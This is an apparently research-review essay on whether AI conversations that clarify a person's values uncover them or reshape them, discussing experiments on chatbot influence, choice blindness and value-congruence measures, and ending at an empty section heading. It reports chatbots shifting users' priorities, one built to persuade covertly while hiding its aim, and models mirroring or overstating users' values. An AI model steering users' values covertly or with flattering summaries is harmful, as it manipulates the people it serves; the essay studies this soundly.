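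The framing of a single sentence can cause the same difficulty. "You would see her on 100 days a year" and "you would be apart for 265 days a year" describe the same arrangement. The AI could give both versions, but this might not remove the effect, because the philosophers who tried to imagine other descriptions of a case were still swayed by the one they had read.

A better precaution is for the AI to let the person add newly remembered items to both lists before it asks for a ranking. It could also tell them that the order of its questions may have affected their answers, though it is uncertain whether this would help. When a reader suggested giving philosophers such a warning, Schwitzgebel thought it might well reduce the effect, but might also strengthen it by making them more anxious to be consistent.

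## What conversations with AI systems do to people's values

Unlike someone answering a pollster's fixed questions, a person talking with an AI can object, change the subject or ask about something the AI left out. This could protect them from the effects of question order and framing, or it could expose them to more influence, because the AI adapts its replies to what they say. In several recent experiments, researchers told chatbots to change people's minds. Rahman and colleagues, whose study the job offer comes from, told theirs not to, which makes their experiment the closest to value clarification.

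### A thinking partner that recommends nothing

Rahman and colleagues gave 200 adults in the United States three dilemmas that people had posted on Reddit. Each set someone's own interests against their ties to other people. One was the job offer in another city. In another, an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law. In the third, a 23-year-old had signed a lease two hours away, although he paid half his family's rent and did most of the caring for a younger sibling with a learning disability.

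For each dilemma, participants wrote at least 30 words of advice. They then read 19 short descriptions of people with different values and rated how similar they were to each person. The descriptions changed every time, but the researchers had tested all three sets on 100 other people and found closely comparable results.

Participants had no AI for the first and third dilemmas. Before advising on the second, 150 participants discussed it with an AI, 50 each with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each sent at least five messages unless ten minutes ran out first. The models had instructions to help people reason without advocating any value or recommending anything. The other 50 participants, the control group, read a fixed text of about 350 words on the same screen. This text, which the researchers had compiled from the three models' outputs, restated considerations already in the dilemma.

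Rahman and colleagues gave each person a single score for "personal focus". They took the person's average rating of values that serve their own interests, such as achievement, power and independence, and subtracted their average rating of values that govern relations with others, such as kindness, tradition and security. A score of zero means the two averages were equal.

All four groups began slightly on the social side, with averages between −0.29 and −0.47. After the conversations, the averages of the three AI groups had crossed to the personal side. Relative to the control group, scores rose by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini, or 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37 standard deviations of the starting scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.46 standard deviations would give someone who started in the middle of the group a stronger personal focus than about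 68% of participants had at the start. Experiments that set out to change people's values, such as those in Russo and colleagues' review, have generally produced effects of about this size.

Most of the shift came from achievement and power, which Schwartz groups as "self-enhancement". Their priority rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points relative to the control group. Concern for others lost priority only relative to other values, since participants' raw ratings of it changed little.

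By the third dilemma, the AI groups' scores were within 0.08 points of the control group's. The AI groups' scores had fallen by 0.20 to 0.27 points since the conversation, while the score of the control group, which had only read a text, had risen by 0.11. The control group's rise therefore accounts for about a third of the narrowing of the gap.

### Satisfied users and borrowed words

After the second dilemma, participants rated the AI on seven measures, including how likeable, intelligent and trustworthy it seemed. All three models scored above the midpoint on every measure. Together, these ratings explained only 7.5% of the variation in how far people's priorities had shifted, which could be due to chance. The control group rated the text it read almost as favourably as the others rated their conversations. A study of this size could have missed a modest link between ratings and shifts,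 but how satisfied people are with an AI seems to be a poor indicator of whether it has influenced them.

Participants picked up some of the AI's language. Rahman and colleagues compared each person's advice with the replies that person had received and with replies the same model had given someone else about the same dilemma. The advice was closer in both wording and meaning to the replies the person had received. People weren't copying, since the longest run of shared words averaged only about one and a half, excluding common words such as "the". Psychologists have found that people tend to adopt opinions they have put in writing, so borrowed language might have caused the shift. However, neither the amount of language people borrowed nor the amount of text they received from the AI explained how far they shifted.

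The participants also didn't become more alike. They moved in the same direction from different starting points, and their advice depended far more on which dilemma they had read than on whether they had talked to an AI. By the third dilemma, however, people in the AI groups varied less than the control group in how sharply they ranked some values above others. Part of this difference arose because the control group had become more varied, and the rest is hard to interpret until someone repeats the experiment.

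The control group leaves other explanations open. Participants who talked to an AI spent 12 to 14 minutes on the second dilemma, compared with 9 minutes for those who read the text. A few more minutes of thinking alone might have had the same effect. The live models could also raise new considerations, unlike the fixed text. Nobody in the experiment talked to another person, and a friend who asked similar questions might have shifted people's priorities just as much.

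The dilemmas were also other people's. Telling a stranger to take a job is easier than leaving one's own partner behind, so someone with a real offer might be harder to sway. But they might also talk to the AI for longer, confide more and come back to it several times. Rahman and colleagues think this could make the effect larger or more lasting.

### A compass near a magnet

Rahman and colleagues compare their result to a nearby magnet temporarily deflecting a compass, which suits the discovery view because the needle has a north to return to. On that view, participants already had a fairly stable ranking of values, and the conversation briefly distorted their reports of it. A defender of discovery could instead argue that the AI helped people admit to an ambition they usually play down, but this is less plausible because people don't normally lose sight of a new realisation about themselves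 within minutes.

The construction view predicts the fading well. Every score came straight after a dilemma and a piece of writing, so participants may have worked out their priorities each time from whatever they had just been thinking about. When they stopped thinking about the AI's considerations, the priority based on them faded too. The view less easily explains why the groups moved back towards their earlier scores instead of somewhere new. The best explanation on this view is that the first and third tasks were alike, so people working out their answers afresh would have reached similar ones.

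On the articulation view, people care about both success and other people, and the conversation gave them more to say about success. This fits the finding that their raw ratings of concern for others hardly changed. But if putting a value into words changes it, some of the change should have lasted, and little did. A defender of the view could reply that participants had put a stranger's problem into words, not their own values.

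The experiment can't show whether the shift faded because time had passed or because participants had turned to a different dilemma. The difference matters for the person with the job offer, who will probably think about the same move for days. Simon and colleagues expected shifts to last longer when people keep returning to a decision. Even a brief shift could have permanent effects if the person accepts the job before it fades.

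### A chatbot with instructions to persuade

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, reported changes in moral judgement that lasted two weeks. They asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the behaviour again. In four of the conversations, the chatbot tried to change the participant's rating of the behaviour, while in the other four it talked about something harmless, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight behaviours again.

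The persuasion closely resembled value clarification. The chatbot had instructions to sound neutral and respectful, to work through questions and comparisons, and never to reveal which way it was leading. To make someone more lenient, it was to bring up considerations such as motives and situational pressure, and to make them stricter, foreseeable harm and alternatives the wrongdoer had neglected. These are all sensible considerations, and someone who heard only one set might not have realized there was another.

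| Chatbot's aim | First rating | After the conversation | Two weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More lenient judgement | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Stricter judgement | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| None (harmless topic) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The figures for stricter judgement come from only 26 people, because the others had rated none of the relevant behaviours below 5. Participants found the persuasive chatbot as likeable and convincing as the harmless one. Teng and colleagues infer from this that people were unaware of the influence, but people can like a chatbot even when they notice it trying to persuade them.

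A more serious problem is that the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, because it tried to lower any rating above 5 and raise any rating below 5. Ratings tend to move that way anyway, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Suppose someone would usually rate the manager's behaviour 6, but gives it 8 because they have just remembered a bad boss. If a researcher asks again later, they will probably give a number closer to 6, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. The steady average for the harmless topics doesn't rule this out, because high first ratings that drifted down could cancel out low ones that drifted up.

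Teng and colleagues responded by splitting the behaviours in the harmless condition into those people had first rated above 5 and those first rated below 5. They compared each set with the matching set in the persuasive condition. Immediately after the conversations, ratings in the harmless condition had not reliably changed in either set, while ratings in the persuasive condition had moved significantly more. Regression to the mean therefore doesn't explain the immediate effect.

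Their evidence that the effect lasted two weeks is weaker. They compared the second ratings with the third and found that high ratings had fallen in the harmless condition but stayed about the same in the persuasive condition. They took this as a sign that the persuasion had lasted. But if ratings fell further without persuasion than with it, the difference the chatbot had made was shrinking. They needed to compare the first ratings with the third to find out how much of that difference remained. For stricter judgements, even their own comparison showed no significant difference. They could have avoided this problem by choosing the chatbot's direction at random, so that it sometimes pushed a rating of 7 towards 9.

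It is also doubtful that the chatbot changed people's values, despite the paper's title. Someone might judge the manager less harshly after thinking about the pressures of the job and still care just as much about fairness. Participants' views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers changed little and inconsistently. They also rated the same eight behaviours each time, so they could rely on remembered arguments or answers. Rahman and colleagues gave people a new dilemma each time, which may partly explain why their effect disappeared so much faster.

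### Neutral questions and open argument

Because Teng and colleagues' other conversations were about subjects such as pets, their experiment can't show what a neutral discussion of the same moral question would have done. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) included such a discussion in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*. They asked 336 US adults to rate, from 1 to 8, whether the government should decrease or increase defence spending. Participants then exchanged at least six messages with one of three chatbots and answered the question again.

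Two of the chatbots argued from the same value, financial prudence, without naming it. One used it to support cuts that would lower the deficit, and the other used it to support essential spending and warn against excessive cuts. The third had instructions to ask balanced questions and avoid persuading anyone.

Support for spending fell by an average of 0.44 points among people who talked to the chatbot that argued for cuts, and by 0.25 points among those who talked to the neutral chatbot, which asked balanced questions. The difference between these two falls was not significant. Support rose by 0.18 points among those who talked to the chatbot that favoured increases.

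This could mean that the balanced questions turned people against defence spending, perhaps by reminding them of schools and hospitals, but the evidence is thin. The fall in the neutral group was not statistically significant. Wise and colleagues' counts imply that 24 people in that group raised their rating and 17 lowered it, so a few large drops must have produced the lower average. Nobody in the study answered the question twice without talking to a chatbot, so some of the change might have happened anyway.

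Wise and colleagues also report a backfire effect, in which an attempt at persuasion pushes people the other way. Their examples include 32 of the 62 liberals who talked to the chatbot that favoured increases. But these 32 people argued with the chatbot and kept their original rating. Only 7 of the 62 (11%) lowered their rating, compared with 13% of the liberals who talked to the neutral chatbot. Among conservatives, 12 of the 35 who heard the case for cuts raised their rating, but so did 9 of the 35 who heard no case. A difference of three people is very weak evidence that the argument backfired.

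The liberals who argued back had a firm opinion and could tell that the chatbot disagreed with it. The person with the job offer could object in the same way if an AI told them that their career should come first. They would find it harder to object to a list that happened to include five points about the job and two about their partner.

Suggestions about wording may be harder still to resist. In *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) studied AI assistants that favoured one side of an issue while helping people write about it. According to Rahman and colleagues, the writers' attitudes moved towards the assistant's side, most writers didn't notice, and warning them about the bias didn't help. This casts doubt on whether an AI could protect people by telling them that the order of its questions may affect their answers.

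Williams-Ceci and colleagues also found that an interactive assistant changed attitudes more than the same suggestions shown as fixed text. This makes it more plausible that the exchange itself, beyond the extra time it took, contributed to the shift in Rahman and colleagues' experiment. However, the writing assistants were deliberately biased, and the researchers measured opinions on particular issues. Someone can change their opinion of a policy without changing how they rank loyalty and achievement.

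### Where a common direction could come from

People who talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini came to value achievement more, although none of the models had been told to promote it. Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models lean towards similar values. Earlier studies found that the values in commercial models' answers resemble those of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, where people tend to give more weight to autonomy and personal success.

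*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models favour some values over others. The researchers took 5,728 dilemmas, originally posted on four Reddit advice forums, from an existing dataset and had GPT-4o name the main value behind each of the two options. In one dilemma, moving to a city represented fulfilment and staying in a small town represented stability. The researchers sorted the resulting 2,288 values into four families: exploration and growth, achievement and impact, security and stability, and benevolence and connection. They then made GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose an option in every dilemma, and counted how often the models chose each family over another.

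Benevolence and connection won least often with all three models. Exploration and growth beat security and stability, but did not differ significantly from achievement and impact in how often they won. Chen and colleagues match growth and achievement to the two groups of values that make up personal focus in Rahman and colleagues' score. If models with this leaning also give growth and achievement more space when they list considerations, people who talk to them might come to give those values more weight.

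This is only indirect evidence, because Chen and colleagues forced the models to choose, while Rahman and colleagues' models were told not to choose. The experiment also didn't compare the models' choices with people's. People who ask for advice about a friendship may often be wondering whether to stay loyal to someone who treats them badly, and a sensible human adviser might also choose against connection in those cases.

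*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) studied the values that Claude expressed in 308,210 real conversations from February 2025, including values that seemed to guide a reply but that Claude never named. For example, when someone complains that their role at work doesn't suit them, an AI might suggest reshaping the role, which expresses personal agency, or using it to build new skills, which expresses professional growth. Both suggestions treat the problem as one about the person's career, even though they seem neutral. An AI that asked whether the job leaves enough time for their family would bring in a different value.

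Claude also repeated people's values back to them. When it supported a value the person had stated, both expressed the same value 20.1% of the time, compared with 1.2% when it strongly resisted the person's values. If the person with the job offer starts by talking about promotion, an AI that mirrors them may talk about growth, and they may take this as independent confirmation that growth is what matters.

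Mirroring doesn't easily explain why people moved in a common direction, though. Rahman and colleagues' participants started slightly on the social side, so an AI that reflected their priorities should have kept them there. Huang and colleagues also couldn't tell whether Claude or the person first raised a shared value, so some of the apparent mirroring may have been people repeating Claude.

Some evidence suggests that models can also lean in the opposite direction. In *LLMs Homogenize Values in Constructive Arguments on Value-Laden Topics*, Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha (2026) asked people in India and the United States to write comments about same-sex marriage or Islam. GPT-4 then rewrote the comments to be more constructive, and the researchers used Schwartz's categories to label the values in 336 pairs of comments.

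| Value | Share in people's comments | Share in GPT-4's versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Universalism (equality and tolerance) | 29.6% | 42.7% |
| Benevolence | 12.1% | 21.2% |
| Security | 18.2% | 10.6% |
| Tradition | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| Conformity | 6.3% | 2.4% |

GPT-4 emphasised concern for others more, which is the opposite of what a general preference for personal success would predict. When it altered the values in comments by opponents of same-sex marriage or Islam, it usually also made the position more neutral or supportive. One participant from India objected that legalising gay marriage would damage the country's culture, and GPT-4 rewrote the comment to say that it wouldn't necessarily do so.

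The instructions partly explain this. Shahid and colleagues asked for comments that were respectful and promoted understanding, and it is hard to write a respectful comment about a minority without some appeal to tolerance. Which values a model favors may therefore depend on the task. The same AI might bring out someone's ambition when they ask about a job and their concern for others when they ask how to settle an argument. In both settings, though, security, tradition and conformity declined relative to other values. All three are on the social side of Rahman and colleagues' score, so someone who wants to stay near home because their family has always lived there may be especially likely to find that an AI gives their reason too little weight.

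The shift towards achievement might also have little to do with the models' values. All three dilemmas came from people considering a step that would benefit themselves, and a ten-minute discussion of such a step will probably cover pay, prospects and independence. Participants then had those subjects fresh in their minds when they rated how much they resembled various people, including ambitious ones. If this is the explanation, a conversation with a human friend would have had much the same effect. The agreement among the three models fits this explanation as well as it fits a shared leaning, because all three were helping people with the same dilemmas.

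## Whether agreeing with an AI's account of your values shows it is right

An AI helping with the job offer will probably end by asking whether its summary sounds right. If the conversation has led the AI to overemphasize achievement, this is the person's main chance to object. Designers of systems that put people's values into words often rely on the same question. The answer is useful only if people can tell a right account of their values from a wrong one. Psychologists have tested a similar ability by secretly giving people false records of their own opinions.

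### An interview, a dialogue and a month of chat

An early system of this kind used GPT-4 as an interviewer. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes how 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and politics, discussed how a chatbot should answer a difficult message, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. People tended to reply with goals, rules or slogans. The interviewer then asked what value a rule was meant to protect, when they had lived by that value, or whom they admired for living by it. It used the answers to write a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things the person pays attention to when choosing. People could edit the card until they were satisfied.

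97% of participants arrived at a card, and 89.1% felt well represented. People who had begun with slogans approved of their cards as much as anyone else. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the interview reached what people cared about underneath the slogans. But the result would be the same if people approved of almost any sympathetic, well-written card. Nobody in the study received a deliberately wrong card, so we cannot determine from the approval figures which explanation is right.

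Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested their system by having it predict people's judgements. They wanted a language model to learn what one person means by a value such as respect. Their 21 participants saw a simulated agent gathering apples on a grid of four orchards, each with its own owner, and explained whether its behaviour was respectful. The model guessed which features each person was going by, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, and suggested others to consider. People could go back over the examples if their idea of respect had changed. The model then asked about the case it was least sure of, using this measure of uncertainty:

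*U* = 1 − |*p* − *q*|

Here *p* is the probability the model gives to "respectful" and *q* the probability it gives to "disrespectful". *U* is 0.1 if these are 0.95 and 0.05, and 1 if both are 0.5.

Participants then labelled 50 cases themselves. The model's accuracy was 68% on cases it had not seen, on a measure where guessing would give 50%. A version that had people's comments on examples but no reflective dialogue scored 59%. In a second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare, and the scores were 65% with the dialogue and 53% without it.

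The dialogue seems to have helped the model predict people's labels, but people labelled the test cases after it. Blair and colleagues report that the model's guesses and suggestions "actively shaped" how participants defined respect. If the model suggests that an agent shows respect by clearing rubbish before it picks apples, and the person comes to agree, the model will predict their labels better, but partly because it changed their mind. This explanation is less likely for the second study, in which only one person went back to revise their view, compared with seven in the first. However, nine people are too few to measure the benefit precisely.

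In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) compared an AI's account of people's values with their own answers. Twenty people in their twenties texted for about a month with "Day", a chatbot built on Claude Sonnet 4. Day's instructions were to chat like a good friend and did not mention values. An AI then read each person's messages and filled in one of Schwartz's questionnaires on their behalf, giving a reason for each of its 57 answers. The participants also filled in the same questionnaire.

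On a scale from 1 to 6, the AI's ratings matched people's own exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. Two ratings chosen at random would be within one point of each other 44% of the time, so the AI did better than chance, but its account was far from precise. It overestimated how much people valued self-direction, the freedom to form their own ideas and choose their own actions, and underestimated how much they valued tradition.

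Agreement can also be high when the AI has learned almost nothing about the individual. For freedom of thought, one part of self-direction, the AI came within one point of people's own ratings about 75% of the time. But it scored only 0.01 on a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, where 0 means no better than chance. The likely reason is that almost everyone rated this value highly, so a high guess was usually close, and few people would object to being told that they like to think for themselves.

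By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values, and 18 agreed that the AI's map of their conversations was accurate. But when they were shown two unlabelled charts of their values, one based on their own questionnaire and the other on the AI's version, 15 chose their own. The map and the chart were different kinds of account, but the results suggest that people may approve of a description when they see it alone and still prefer another when they see both.

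### Secretly reversed answers

Choice blindness is people's failure to notice that someone has switched the outcome of their choice. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first experiment on it, in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while holding the photograph. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. They failed to notice 87% of these swaps at the time, and some praised features that only the rejected face had.

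Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) did something similar with moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They approached 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated statements of general principle, such as whether a society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity. The others rated statements about current issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

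The researchers then asked people to turn back to the first page, read out three of their answers and explain them. Two of the three statements now meant the opposite. The original wording was on a slip of paper that stuck to the back of the clipboard when the person turned the page, which uncovered a reversed version. Someone who had strongly agreed that governments should not monitor email now seemed to have strongly agreed that they should.

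People noticed only about 47% of the reversals, even counting those who said afterwards that something had felt wrong. Of the participants, 69% missed at least one of the two reversals, and 53% clearly argued at least once for the opposite of what they had marked. People missed reversals of strong opinions too, including 31% of those where their original answer was at the very end of the scale. Participants who said their moral opinions were strong in general were no better at noticing the reversals.

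The statement about welfare and integrity ranks one value above another, as the AI's summary does for the person with the job offer. People corrected 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues, not a reliable difference. So they seem to have found their most general moral commitments no easier to recognise than their views on the news.

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, studied what happens after people accept a false answer. At a Swedish university, 140 people used a tablet to rate political proposals from 0 to 100. The tablet then showed them four of their answers, two of which it had moved to the opposite side of the scale. Half the participants only stated the position shown, while the other half also explained why they held it. Everyone could change an answer by pressing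 a button. They rated the same proposals again a few minutes later and about a week later. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 232 people.

In both experiments, people accepted about half of the false answers. The table shows the share of later ratings that were on the opposite side of the scale from the person's original answer, with the first experiment's figure listed first.

| What happened to the original answer | Minutes later | A week later |
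| --- | --- | --- |
| Tablet changed it, person accepted the change | 73%, 67% | 41%, 47% |
| Tablet changed it, person corrected it | 10%, 6% | 10%, 8% |
| Tablet left it alone | 11%, 13% | 12%, 17% |

Giving reasons made the change larger. Strandberg and colleagues combined the two experiments and estimated that, a week later, ratings were still about 10 points closer to the false answer if people had only acknowledged it, and about 20 points closer if they had also explained it.

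These figures probably exaggerate the effect, because people who accepted a false answer had been less sure of their original one, which might have drifted anyway. It is fairer to compare all the answers the tablet changed, including those people corrected, with all the answers it left alone, because it chose at random which answers to change. By that comparison, the false answers moved later ratings by 12 or 13 points within minutes. After a week, the effect was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, found that people came to like a face more after a swap, but according to Strandberg and colleagues this effect had disappeared a week later.

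A Scientific American article about the experiments suggests that people's attitudes shift because they don't defend themselves, as they would against criticism, from what they take to be their own opinion. Strandberg and colleagues don't consider this irrational, since people who believe they gave an answer an hour ago can reasonably assume they had grounds for it.

When the tablet didn't alter an answer, these people's average rating barely changed over the week. Most of them apparently had an opinion, and many still accepted its opposite. This is a problem for a strict constructionist, who might say that they had no opinions to get wrong. It is also a problem for the discovery view, which usually relies on people to recognise a correct account when they see one.

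### How much a yes is worth

We can use the detection rates to estimate how strongly agreement supports an account. Suppose an AI gives 100 people an account of how they rank two values, and 50 of the accounts are right while the other 50 reverse the true ranking. Suppose also that people accept every right account and half of the reversed ones. Then 75 people agree, and the account is right for 50 of them, so agreement raises the chance that an account is right from 50% to 67%. On the same assumptions, an objection would prove that the account was wrong, which makes it much stronger evidence than agreement.

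People may be more or less careful in real conversations than in these experiments. The person with the job offer knows that the AI wrote the summary, so they may read it more critically than they would read their own answers. They may also be more alert because the subject is their own life, although *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* found no such difference among young people. But an AI's mistake will usually be an exaggeration, which is probably harder to notice than a reversal. Hall and colleagues found that people caught more of the reversals that moved their answers a long way, but those were also the answers they had felt most strongly about. Strandberg and colleagues leave open whether false feedback would change personal values as it changed political attitudes.

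### A summary that slightly overstates ambition

Suppose the person has told the AI that they might enjoy leading a team one day and would be glad to get away from the manager who passed them over. The AI writes in its summary that leading a team is central to what they want, and that they also care about their partner's happiness. The person would have called leading a team "nice" rather than "central", but they did bring it up and the summary is flattering, so they say it sounds right.

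The AI then asks why leading a team is so important to them. They remember training a new colleague and feeling proud when she did well. The memory is genuine, but they have used it to explain an exaggerated claim, much as the participants explained their false answers. Next, the AI asks whether they would regret turning down something so central to them, which treats its own exaggeration as fact. If the AI remembers past conversations, it may start from the same assumption next week.

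A rough calculation suggests this could matter when two values are nearly tied. In the political experiments, the false answers were about 50 points away from the real ones, and people who accepted them kept a shift of 10 to 20 points, a fifth to two fifths of the distance. Suppose someone would rate the importance of their relationship at 70 out of 100 and their career at 67, but the AI's summary implies a career rating of 77. If the same fraction of this 10-point overstatement lasted, they would rate their career between 69 and 71 a week later, which could put it first. The experiments don't show that small overstatements have proportional effects. The same error wouldn't change which came first for someone who rated their career at 40, but people who ask for help with a decision are often close to undecided.

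Objecting does not always undo the influence, either. In the second political experiment, Strandberg and colleagues timed the people who had to give reasons. Among those who corrected a false answer, the ones who had spent longer on it shifted further towards that answer. The researchers had the impression that these people had often started to argue for the false position before correcting it. The person with the job offer might spend several minutes explaining why leadership is central to them, then decide that "central" is too strong, and still value leadership a little more than before.

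### The mistakes people catch

One argument for trusting the AI's closing question is that people do reject some accounts of their values, as in several examples from Yun and colleagues. The AI rated one man 5 out of 6 for wanting power over others, partly because he liked to provoke the chatbot to see how it would react. He had given himself a 2, and explained that he was curious about people and didn't want to control them. The AI gave another man a 2 for wanting to be wealthy, partly because he had eaten a cheap kebab for lunch. He had given himself a 5, and found the connection "super forced". A woman had told the chatbot that she was embarrassed to exist, and the AI concluded that avoiding shame was extremely important to her. She kept her own rating of 3 because she didn't much care what other people thought of her.

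So people can notice an exaggeration, a piece of irrelevant evidence, or a confusion between two motives. But these participants could see the AI's reasons next to their own ratings. In an ordinary conversation, the person with the job offer would have neither. If they had written down beforehand how much they wanted to lead a team, they would have been more likely to notice that "central" was too strong.

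People are also good at rejecting accounts that sound nothing like them. Yun and colleagues had participants write questions they might ask a potential friend, then rate from 1 to 6 how much unlabelled answers sounded like their own. Answers the AI based on their chats averaged 4.83, and answers it wrote as their opposite averaged 2.27. But answers based on randomly chosen values averaged 3.70, slightly above the midpoint. Some participants said these were pleasant or general enough to suit anyone.

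In the first political experiment, people who corrected the false version had also been more confident in their original answer, averaging 70 out of 100, compared with 56 when they accepted it. In the second, the averages were 77 and 58. People who did better on a short test of resisting obvious but wrong answers also made more corrections, while those who were more involved in politics did not. The link with confidence is discouraging for value clarification, because people are most likely to catch an AI's mistakes about things they are already sure of. The person with the job offer would probably object if the AI said they didn't care about their partner, but they are much less sure how much their partner matters to them compared with their career.

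People sometimes disagree with an AI's account of their values because they have made a mistake themselves. Two participants in Yun and colleagues' study realised from the AI's reasons that they had misread survey questions. Another thought that people sometimes answer such surveys in a way that makes them feel better about themselves. Disagreement is therefore weaker evidence against the account than the calculation above assumed, though it still gives the AI something specific to ask about.

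An AI's mistakes may be hardest to catch when they concern something the person never discussed with it. One participant had rated the security and stability of his country 5 out of 6. Answering on his behalf, the AI rated it 2 and explained that he didn't really think about it, but the subject had never come up in their chats. He read this explanation and decided it was true. Yun and colleagues see this as trusting the AI too much. He may instead have given the survey a conventional answer and become more honest after reading the AI's explanation. His agreement fits both interpretations. If the person with the job offer has an ageing parent nearby whom nobody has mentioned, the AI's summary will leave the parent out, and the person will have no false statement to reject.

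## How to test whether a dialogue found a value or made one

If agreeing with a summary proves so little, researchers need another way to tell whether a dialogue has worked. Medical researchers, who have the most experience with this problem, often judge value clarification by values congruence, the match between a person's stated values and the option they choose. A patient who says that avoiding surgery matters most and then picks radiotherapy has made a congruent choice.

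### What the medical trials found

Witteman and colleagues found 33 articles reporting randomised trials of 43 clarification methods. Patients who did an explicit clarification exercise were 4 percentage points less likely than those who didn't to make a choice that conflicted with their stated values. They also scored 0.20 standard deviations lower on decisional conflict, a questionnaire measure of how unsure people feel about a choice. Both effects are small. About 25 patients would have to do an exercise to prevent one choice that conflicts with their stated values, and only 11 of the trials measured such choices.

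Congruence between patients' values and their choices improved most with decision analysis, in which patients rate how much each feature of a treatment matters and a model calculates which treatment fits best. Witteman and colleagues caution that this may reflect "similarities between the process and the outcome". A patient who has just seen that radiotherapy best fits their ratings may choose it because of that result.

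The choice of exercise also affected what people called important. In research on prostate cancer screening, men who chose between whole screening options became slightly less likely to name the risk of dying as the most important feature, while men who rated and ranked the features gave that risk more importance. Neither exercise changed whether the men intended to have the test. A man's choice could therefore count as congruent with his stated values after one exercise but not the other, even if what he wanted hadn't changed.

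Open discussion, the method most like a conversation with an AI, did not produce strong results. In one trial, 700 women with a close relative who had had breast or ovarian cancer were considering a genetic test. Discussion made the test's risks and limitations seem more important to them and its benefits less important, but did not change how many intended to take it.

### Why a matching choice proves little

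A later trial shows how the measure can become circular. In *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024) asked 282 people who had had other cancers to imagine choosing between surgery and radiotherapy for lung cancer. Some did an adaptive conjoint analysis, in which software showed them 12 pairs of unnamed treatments, chose each pair based on their earlier answers, and worked out how much each treatment feature mattered to them. Others ranked a list of features or did no exercise.

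The conjoint exercise did not make people feel clearer about their values or less conflicted, but their odds of making a choice congruent with their values were about 2.4 times those of people who did no exercise. Yılmaz and colleagues had not planned to measure congruence, and they advise caution because their measure was only a rough proxy. They inferred the conjoint group's values from the exercise itself. In every pair, the treatment on the left stood for radiotherapy and the one on the right for surgery, so people had in effect rehearsed the final choice 12 times, and it would be surprising if their inferred values had not matched it.

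The conjoint exercise may also have changed what people wanted. On a scale from 0 for surgery to 10 for radiotherapy, the average preference was 5.00 after the exercise and 6.28 without it. People who didn't do the exercise ranked the features only after stating their preference, so they could have adjusted their ranking to match it.

The same circularity can arise with the job offer. Suppose the AI's summary exaggerates how much the person wants to lead a team, and they accept the summary and then take the job. A researcher would record their choice as congruent. If they turned the job down because they had never wanted to lead a team that much, the researcher would record the choice as incongruent. A dialogue could therefore produce perfect congruence either by uncovering people's real priorities or by giving them new ones.

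Researchers could instead compare the choice with what people said before the exercise. This avoids the circularity, but it counts a change of mind as a failure even when someone realised during the exercise that their first answer was wrong. Researchers could also ask about regret. In one of the trials that Witteman and colleagues reviewed, regret fell, but only a year after patients had acted on their decision. However, people may come to approve of whichever option they took, so a lack of regret is weak evidence that the exercise found a value they already held.

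### Stated priorities and repeated choices

A long series of choices might reveal more than a single one. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used data from 1,396 people who had stated how important seven qualities of an AI's responses were to them, such as being factual or creative. They had then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. For each quality, the researchers chose a measurable feature of the text. For factual responses, they counted numbers and capitalised words.

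People who gave a quality higher priority did not reliably reward the matching feature. The average effect was 0.09 points on a 100-point scale, which could be due to chance (p = 0.30). People did reward length, by 5.56 points per standard deviation, but their ranking of the seven qualities did not predict how much they rewarded it.

The mismatch between people's stated priorities and their ratings doesn't show that they invented those priorities for the survey, because it came at least partly from the measure. Capital letters are a poor guide to whether a response is informative. When Chen, Zheng and Zhu used other participants' opinions of how factual or creative each model was, people did give higher ratings to models that were strong on the qualities they had prioritised. A researcher who measured loyalty by counting the evenings someone spent at home could make a similar mistake, because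 people may stay in to be with their partner or to avoid their friends.

The researchers also found stable differences in how much weight people gave to features such as length. But each person typically had only six conversations, and weights estimated from half of them barely predicted those from the other half, with an average correlation of 0.02. So differences between people can be real even when there are too few conversations to measure any one person's weights.

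### Varying the dialogue

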